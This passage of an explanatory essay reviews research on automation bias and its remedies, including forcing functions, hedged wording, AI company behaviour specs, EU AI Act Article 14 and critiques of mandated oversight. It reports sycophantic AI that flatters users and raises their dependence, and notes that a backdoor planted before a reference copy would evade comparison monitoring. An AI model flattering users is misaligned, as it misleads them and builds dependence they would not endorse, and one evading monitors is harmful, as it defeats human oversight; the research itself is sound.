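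The results are less clear for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who said afterwards that they had felt accountable double-checked the automation more. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported the same pattern for students and commercial pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. But nobody assigned that feeling at random, so it may not have caused the extra checking. A conscientious pilot probably both feels accountable and checks more. Pilots are also already accountable for their flying at work, so an experimenter can't add much accountability.

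*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a test in which 52 students had to tell friend from enemy with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more mistakes with the less reliable aid, unless they were held accountable. This is consistent with accountable people compensating for a bad aid, but the four groups, of about 13 students each, were too small to establish it.

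Lawyers are accountable to a judge for the citations they file, yet some still file invented ones without looking the cases up. Accountability seems to work only if people realise at the time that something could be wrong. It can also have the opposite of the intended effect, because an official who expects blame for overruling an algorithm, but none for following it, has a good reason to follow it.

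### Letting people see the system fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used the space-capsule simulator to compare warning people that an aid can fail with also letting it fail while they use it. They analysed results from 23 engineering students, all of whom had heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid reported all ten faults to one group but missed two of the ten for the other. After each round, the experimenter told both groups how many faults they had caught.

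In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% (two of eleven) of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the warned group did nearly as well as the other, with 22% missing it. The warned students had learned about as much from one real failure as they would have from the training, but on a ship or in a hospital that failure could have done serious harm.

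The students who had experienced failures also looked up about a third more readings while the aid was silent. This extra checking is a drawback of the remedy, and it could be significant for an operator with other work to do.

Training with missed faults didn't make people less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the test, about three quarters of each group followed it. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the function they have seen fail and go on trusting the others. A driver who has been sent down a road that doesn't exist may check the next odd turn more carefully but still not watch for a low bridge that the device doesn't warn about.

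A trainer therefore has to stage each kind of failure separately, and can stage only the kinds that somebody has thought of. The groups were also small, and the test came on the same day as the training. The students might well have stopped checking again after a few months without a failure. Airports deal with this problem by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of luggage, so that screeners regularly have something to find and learn whether they found it.

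### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can show people where to look, which makes checking quicker and more likely to succeed, but it can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources and visible contradictions within a wrong explanation were both associated with less overreliance.

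*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) explains such differences by weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. In five experiments, people looked for the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), the experiments had 731 participants in total, and explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze. A person can see within seconds whether a route drawn on a difficult maze goes through a wall. But if the AI describes the route in a long paragraph, the person might as well accept the answer or solve the maze without help.

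On this account, people who ignore a long explanation are roughly following the checking rule, so the remedy is to give them something they can verify quickly. A link to the judgment protects a lawyer better than three paragraphs on why the case is relevant. A driver can check "unpaved for the next 6 km" by looking at the road, but has nothing to check "fastest route" against.

*AI Watchdog* also mentions an experiment in which people saw only part of an AI's solution. They relied on wrong answers less than people who got no explanation, but more than people who saw the complete solution. This is consistent with people needing to see enough of the working to find the mistake. In the SNSF article, the St. Gallen researchers propose telling drivers more about each route. This might help for the same reason, but nobody seems to have tested whether it leads drivers to check.

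### Deciding before seeing the advice

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time.

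Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait, or ask for the advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't single out deciding first as the best of them. The researchers kept the results of 199 people, who identified the right ingredient this often:

| Questions | No AI | Advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
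|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of people who followed the wrong advice from 64% to 48%. On the questions where the advice was wrong, people in the forcing group still did much worse than people who had no AI, and forcing made no significant difference to the overall score.

The overall score hardly moved because people lost some of the benefit of correct advice. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, about 72% of people with plain explanations chose correctly, compared with about 67% of people with a forcing design. So w was 19 and r was about 5, which puts the threshold at an error rate of about 21%. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong one time in ten, these designs would have slightly reduced the number of correct choices. The 5-point loss is uncertain because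 it comes from rounded averages, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also reports that forcing reduced reliance on correct advice.

People found the forcing designs more complex. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. Among those people, forcing raised accuracy after wrong advice from 2% to 11% on the full task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its replacement. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

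Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* mentions a trial with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. It is very hard to tell from a file who will become violent, even with careful thought, so forcing people to think can't help much. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

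Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested asking people questions about an AI's plan rather than having them make a decision beforehand. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI, and planted errors in three of the five. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

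Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. It beat the "what if" question, but its advantage over no question wasn't statistically significant. People who answered it had higher raw scores than people who had no question, but less than half the odds of an accurate judgement in the statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants. The model also reverses the raw result that people did worse on the tasks with errors, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards in it. If so, the question about assumptions worked better than the researchers report. Until somebody settles this, the trial is weak evidence either way.

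People preferred the "what if" question even though it did worse, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers would have picked the less effective one.

The effect of extra effort also depends on who has to make it. In Beck and colleagues' annotation experiment, disagreeing with the AI took extra effort, and participants accepted more of its mistakes. A designer who wants more checking should require the effort before people can accept the AI's answer.

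### How the AI expresses itself

A chatbot usually sounds the same whether its answer is right or wrong. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of whom had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine introduced answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Accuracy seems to have improved because people followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

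Hedging helps only if the AI does it more often when it is wrong. Suppose an AI gives wrong answers 10% of the time, and hedges 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Then 40% of its hedged answers are wrong, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who checks only the hedged answers will check 15% of all answers and see 60% of the mistakes. If the AI hedged right and wrong answers equally often, hedging wouldn't help people decide which answers to check, and they would presumably learn to ignore it.

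The risk is that people who have learned to expect uncertain wording when the AI may be wrong will be less likely to check the other 40% of its mistakes, which are worded confidently.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how accurate language models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make them more accurate. Wording that reflected the model's own confidence estimate narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the answers were and how accurate they actually were.

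Flattery is a different problem because it affects people who consult an AI to check themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond to an AI that takes their side in a personal conflict. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, the flattering AI left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A developer who trains a model on users' ratings may therefore unintentionally make it more flattering. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

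### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and shouldn't flatter people or try to make them rely on it. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. It also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it, as trust in a good encyclopedia does.

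In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models not to flatter users, and to express uncertainty when it would affect what the user does. It ranks responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance, which is a separate concern from whether people check facts.

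These statements describe what the companies are aiming for. They don't show that the models behave this way, or that users check more when the models do. Kim's experiment gives some reason to think that honest hedging would help, but it used a fictional system whose expressions of uncertainty were controlled by the experimenters.

Anthropic's test of whether people would endorse their reliance on an AI on reflection is a sensible standard for someone who knows they are relying on it. It is less useful for people who have slipped into what Taddeo calls "trust and forget", since they aren't reflecting on their reliance. A company could measure how well different versions of a model keep people checking by assigning the versions to users at random, planting harmless errors, and counting how many people catch them.

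### Rules and organisations

Taddeo, who considers design fixes piecemeal, has a second reason for preferring general rules. The correct way to trust technology depends on what kind of society people want, such as an open and tolerant one, and an interface designer can't settle that. This is convincing for questions such as which errors a court should tolerate in a risk score. But the effect of a rule that people must supervise a system still depends on the training and the screen they are given. Both training courses in the space-capsule experiment would satisfy a rule that operators must know the aid can fail, yet 80% of one group missed the first unreported fault, compared with 18% of the other.

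CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the causes of automation bias among users, technical design and organisations. One of its recommendations is to set standards for how well users must understand a system before they use it. That seems reasonable but may not be enough, since the warned students understood that their aid could fail.

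Organisations can also take over some of the checking. Taddeo and colleagues propose constantly comparing an AI system with a protected copy. They recognise that the threshold for an alert is hard to choose, because alerts for every difference may make monitoring unmanageable, while alerts for only large differences may let an attack through. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and one in 1,000 differs harmlessly from the copy's, an alert for every difference will give staff 100 false alerts a day, which they will probably start to dismiss. Taddeo and colleagues think that harmless differences would be rare in systems built in-house and hardened against attack, so that even an alert for every difference might be practical.

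Comparing a system with its copy can show that the system has changed, but not that it was wrong from the start. If an attacker planted a backdoor before the copy was made, both versions have it and will make the same mistake on the same input. The Royal Majesty's position alarm failed in much the same way. Taddeo and colleagues propose the scheme but report no trial of it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

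The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, policing, credit and medical devices, but not ordinary map apps. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people in charge can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias.

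These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. There is therefore no evidence yet of how Article 14 affects behaviour.

The experiments suggest that the different parts of Article 14 of the EU AI Act will not work equally well. A stop button doesn't help someone who isn't watching the system. Awareness of automation bias is close to what Skitka taught her most successful group, who still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The duty to make output interpretable is more promising, provided that companies read it as a duty to make output easy to check. The article sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor has to catch.

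For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate confirmation should work better than the pairing in Skitka's study, where two people shared a screen and could leave the checking to each other. But if both people only compare the same two photographs, they are likely to make the same mistake, as with the Detroit match to Robert Williams.

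### Ben Green's objection to required oversight

Ben Green, who researches government technology, argues that laws like this can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the requirement makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable because an agency can point to the person in charge. When something goes wrong, that person may also take the blame for a system they couldn't realistically have supervised.

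He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan and could reject it before the agency adopted the system.

One reply is that Green's first claim is too broad, because people supervise quite well when a mistake is easy to see, as participants in Beck's experiment did with misspelt or invented numbers. Green's objection still applies to predictions about people, which governments often use algorithms to make and where checking reveals very little. Judges who overrode a bail algorithm mostly did worse than the algorithm.

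Another reply is that human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A defendant can explain their circumstances to a judge, and a judge can be required to give reasons. That is a good argument for keeping a judge, but it doesn't justify telling the defendant that the judge will notice when the score is wrong.

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of the evidence but concludes instead that oversight should assume from the start that supervisors may be incompetent or have bad incentives, as democracies do with officials. His principles include collective decisions, limited terms and transparency. Collective decisions would address the worry about a single tired reviewer, but a committee that sees only the algorithm's output is no better able to find its errors.

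Green's plan could also fail in practice if legislators drop the requirement for a human supervisor but never get round to the public review. Agencies could then use the same algorithms with nobody watching. It would be safer to keep the requirement and add his demand for evidence. An agency could collect that evidence by inserting known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. If the reviewers caught only about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the agency would struggle to present them to the public as a safeguard.
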